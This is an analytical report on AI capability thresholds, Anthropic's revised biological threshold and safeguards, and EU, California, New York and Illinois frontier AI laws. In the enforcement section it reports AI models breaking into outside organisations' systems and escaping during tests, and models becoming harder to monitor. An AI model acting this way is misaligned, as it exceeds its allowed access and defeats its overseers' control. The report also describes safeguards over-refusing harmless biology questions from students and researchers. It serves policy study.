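The wording of the threshold had changed two weeks earlier. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and says in its list of policy updates that it made the change to better track "the threat model of concern". That may be true, since almost any good scientific tool gives some help to a team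 of experts. But replacing a specialist is harder than assisting a team, and a model that "can significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers seems closer to crossing the old threshold than the new one. Anthropic should have assessed Mythos 5 against both versions and published both results.

The finding may have made less difference to users than it seems. Under its policy, Anthropic plans protections for CB-2 that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover a wider range of uses. Claude Fable 5, the generally available model Anthropic announced with Mythos 5, already had safeguards for research biology. The website gentic.news points out that Anthropic introduced protections in response to both thresholds, though Anthropic found that the model had met only one. The website argues that gaps in measurement bias such findings towards "not crossed", and suggests adding intermediate warning levels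 so that missing evidence counts in favour of caution.

### The price of precaution

There is a strong case for adopting safeguards even when it is uncertain whether a model exceeds a threshold. The models in the 2025 trial had a 13% chance of exceeding the invented threshold. If safeguards would prevent the resulting harm, they are worth adopting as long as the harm would cost more than about eight times as much as they do, which an epidemic easily would.

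However, Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticized the system for switching to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Some of the people asking will be students, doctors and vaccine researchers. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions for trusted users, which should help established laboratories more than a student working alone.

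The public also learns less from a precautionary designation than from a finding based on evidence. "High" could mean that a model has helped novices in a trial, or only that nobody has run a good enough trial. OpenAI has given that rating to both ChatGPT agent and Astra, more than a year apart, and readers cannot tell from the label alone how much more dangerous the newer model is. A sceptic can fairly say that the threshold was met without any evidence that the model would cause harm, and may take the next warning less seriously.

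Once a company has activated its safeguards, the result of a trial no longer affects whether it may release the model, so it has less reason to pay for one. This is also a safety risk, because the company still needs to know how much the model helps attackers. The 5% or 20% who get past the filters matter much more if the model triples their chance of success than if it raises it by a tenth.

Doubt would also be a much less acceptable trigger for a halt. A company can add a filter because of a 13% chance of danger and remove it later if the evidence improves. It would probably not give up a model worth billions on the same evidence, and might lower its estimate of the danger to keep the model. This may be one reason "cannot rule out" has worked as well as it has in biology, where it led companies to use a safeguard they had already built.

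Companies could keep the precaution while preserving more information about the risk. They could state in advance what probability of uplift triggers the safeguards, such as a 5% chance that a model doubles novices' success rate. They could also publish whether each designation rests on evidence of uplift or on the lack of evidence against it, and set a date for a trial to test whether the model helps novices. Hong and colleagues have shown that such a trial is possible. A trial with 640 people instead of their 153 would cost about four times as much, which the largest developers could afford to share.

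## Thresholds in European and American law

The companies chose their biological thresholds voluntarily, but the European Union and California now legally require frontier developers to have thresholds. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027 and Illinois a year later. All four leave the company to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. They differ mainly in what officials can do if they disagree with a company's decision. The EU can evaluate a model and take it off the market, while California can fine a company for breaking its own rules or misleading the public, but not for setting a lax threshold.

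### Which models the laws cover

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify the most powerful models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over.

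Those two models would probably be about equally dangerous, and the Act allows for such cases. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that the model is an exception.

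The three American states use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations. California's count includes computation used for later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The states also reserve their most important duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In California, these duties currently apply to about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers would not have those duties, but the EU's rules would still apply if it sold the model in Europe.

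### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks, but it gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The Code requires a framework, which Mistral had not published by the Seoul deadline.

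The rules on thresholds are in Commitment 4 of the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Under Measure 4.1, a company divides each systemic risk into tiers, which must

- refer to the model's capabilities, although the company may add its propensities or an estimate of the risk,
- be measurable, and
- include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

Without an unreached tier, a company whose model had passed its highest threshold would have no threshold for identifying further increases in risk. Companies also estimate when their models will reach higher tiers, and METR's (2025) template framework, based mainly on the Code, has a section for these estimates. A company may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks the Code singles out: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

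The company then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risks are acceptable, individually and together. It must include a safety margin, though the Code doesn't specify how large. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. Raman and colleagues had asked for such a margin five months earlier.

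Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

The Code requires capability tiers to be measurable, so it is stricter than the Seoul commitments, which let companies base a threshold on almost anything. A tier defined as "meaningful" help with a weapon does not seem measurable unless the company also names a test and a score. The requirement applies only to the tiers, however, and whether the safeguards are good enough for a given tier is still largely a matter of judgement, as it is under the Seoul commitments.

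The company also decides how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks that setting the criteria in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. That is a little optimistic, because a company could still update its framework to loosen a threshold after seeing a model's results. But it would have to give reasons and send the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models.

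### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

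So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release.

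OpenAI and Anthropic have had to answer more questions. That summer, their models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that on 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

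No fine or finding of a breach appears to have followed by early December. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations may come later. Four months is not long for a first case under a new law, but Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years, and most of that time has passed.

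A bigger concern is how much the Commission can find out for itself. Companies must report serious incidents, but Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for all AI Office staff working on AI safety.

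A regulator that learns of a break-in from the press is unlikely to notice when a company places its model one tier too low. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, made a similar complaint. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about test results and computation, and to go beyond asking questions to using evaluations, withdrawals and fines where necessary.

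### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act may not apply to some of the most dangerous models. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. Some lawyers conclude that the summer's incidents fall outside the Act because the models escaped during testing.

A Commission official said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as one did in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* expects this broad reading to lead to the first legal disputes over the Act. The official's reading would let the Commission act after an escape but do little to prevent one, because no legal duty applies before the model escapes, when a threshold is supposed to make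 the company strengthen its isolation.

A model that a company uses only for its own work raises a similar problem. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding text, exempts purely internal uses under certain conditions. The same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Lawyers can therefore cite it to argue for or against exempting an internal model with systemic risk, and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

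The gap matters more as companies use their best models to do AI research. Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research, for example, mainly concerns models used inside the company. If the exemption covers such models, a company could avoid the European rules by using its most powerful model only internally.

The Code goes further than this reading of the Act, because Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as release. But any fine would be for breaching the Act, and a signatory could argue that the Act did not apply to its internal model.

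### California names the harm

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and explicitly covers internal use. It also defines the harm more exactly than most company frameworks do. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion.

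The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.

The statute requires both the behaviours and the damage, though summaries sometimes present them as alternatives. A chemical attack that injured 40 people would not be catastrophic under this definition. Neither would $2 billion of fraud spread over thousands of separate thefts, even though a single theft of that size would be. The law therefore excludes the slow, cumulative harms that Raman and colleagues wanted to count. For sudden harms, its threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's first policy.

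The statute specifies how large the harm must be, but not how likely it must be or which capabilities make it foreseeable. A large developer must write and publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Two companies could comply with different thresholds, one set at the point where a model doubles novices' success in a laboratory and the other where half of all novices succeed.

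The developer must then follow its framework. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks the framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the bill digest carried by CalMatters, a Californian news organisation.

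Brookings describes SB 53 as turning a patchwork of self-regulation into a system of concrete duties. That description fits the law's publishing and reporting requirements. The law also requires companies to have a threshold, but it lets each company decide what that threshold is, as the Seoul commitments did.

### One model under both laws

Cedar is an invented developer with annual revenue equivalent to €2 billion. It has signed the European Code and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so it must follow both sets of rules. Its framework uses a virology test to define three tiers of biological risk. If a model scores below 40, Cedar will release it with ordinary safeguards. If it scores from 40 to 70, Cedar will release it only if the safeguards stop at least 95% of attacks in red-teaming. Cedar won't release a model that scores above 70.

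The model scores 62, which leaves one tier unreached, as the Code requires. The safeguards stop 184 of 200 attacks, or 92%.

In Europe, Cedar must not release the model yet, because by its own criteria the risk is unacceptable. Cedar has to improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. Suppose a better filter stops 194 of 200 attacks, or 97%. This meets the target, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks that get through runs from about 1% to 6%, so the true share could be above the permitted 5%. The Code requires a margin for this uncertainty, and the AI Office could reasonably ask Cedar for a larger test. If the filter stopped 970 of 1,000 attacks, the upper end of the interval would be close to 4%.

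In California, Cedar can't release the model at 92% either, but only because its own framework forbids it. At 97%, Cedar may release the model after publishing a report on it that includes a summary of the risk assessment. The law doesn't require a margin for uncertainty, so 194 out of 200 is enough.

The difference is greater if Cedar lowers the requirement from 95% to 90% after the first test. Under California law, it can publish the new framework with its reasons, then release the model at 92%. No official has to approve the change. In Europe, Cedar can also revise its framework, but it has to justify its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the Commission disagrees, it can evaluate the model itself and require Cedar to strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model.

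If Cedar instead keeps the model for its own research, California's law is stricter. It requires Cedar to cover that use in its framework and send the state a summary of the risks. The AI Act might not apply at all, depending on how a court read its exemption for internal models.

Fines would also influence the decision. Cedar would face a maximum fine of €60 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California, or about 0.05% of its annual revenue.

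### New York and Illinois

New York almost enacted a stronger law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A company that fully followed a lax framework could still have broken this rule.

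The prohibition will never apply to anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators. The signed text still required safeguards against unreasonable risk before release, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* points out. The agreed amendment removed the prohibition, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, another encyclopedia article. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, nine months before the law was due to take effect.

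Courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to dangerous products, though "unreasonable" is vague and a court might have needed years to settle what it meant. With the ban gone, New York cannot challenge a release on the ground that the model is too dangerous.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, and requires developers to publish a framework and review it at least once a year. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The act also creates an office with rulemaking power in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

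Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement. New York's bill originally included one, but legislators dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

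| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Outside check | External testing of the most capable models | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit |
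| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes the Illinois audits as a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification. The audits are compliance reviews of the kind Homewood and colleagues described. An auditor could catch Cedar releasing its model at 92% when its framework required 95%, but would have no reason to object if the framework had required only 50%.

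Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country. The White House accord also provides for outside audits, but it is voluntary. A company that has to pay for an Illinois audit anyway may find it convenient to use the same auditor for the accord.

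### Whether fines encourage vaguer promises

Like compliance reviews, fines give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. If Cedar had promised only "appropriate safeguards", it could have released its model at 92% in California without much legal risk, so a lawyer would probably advise it to take the number out of its promise.

Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, told Cybersecurity Law Report that the words "foreseeable" and "material" in the definitions in New York's amended act give companies flexibility. They need not "catastrophize" and can leave out risks that they can plausibly regard as immaterial or unforeseeable. Borgia meant this as reassurance, and a law that required companies to plan for every imaginable disaster would be unworkable. But the risks in this field mostly involve events that have never happened, so companies have ample room to call them unforeseeable.

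There is little evidence yet that fines have had this effect. Anthropic and Meta both withdrew firm promises to stop within four months of SB 53 taking effect, which fits the theory. But Anthropic cited competition as its reason, and $1 million is trivial for either company. Bad publicity or a shareholder lawsuit would cost far more, and both were possible before the law existed, so the fines probably add a little to an existing incentive.

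The best reply is that regulators can review the framework as well as the company's compliance with it. This works best in the EU, where the Code requires measurable tiers, so a vague threshold can itself be a breach. SaferAI scored the frameworks poorly, so the AI Office should not find it hard to identify weak ones. It doesn't appear to have publicly rejected any so far. A company that expected a rejection would have a reason to be precise, and the possible fine is large enough to matter.

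In New York, the new office might use its rulemaking power to ask for more specific thresholds, although it is unclear how far that power extends. California has no equivalent. Its ban on false statements prohibits a company from lying about its framework but doesn't require the framework to be clear. The Illinois auditors could help indirectly by reporting that a promise was too vague to audit, provided that the state allows this and people read the report.

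Legislators could reduce the problem without choosing the thresholds themselves. They could require companies to name, for every threshold, a test and the result that would cross it, as the Code almost does. They could also let a company loosen a threshold only for models it has not yet tested. Cedar could then have lowered its requirement to 90% for its next model, but would still have had to fix the safeguards on this one.
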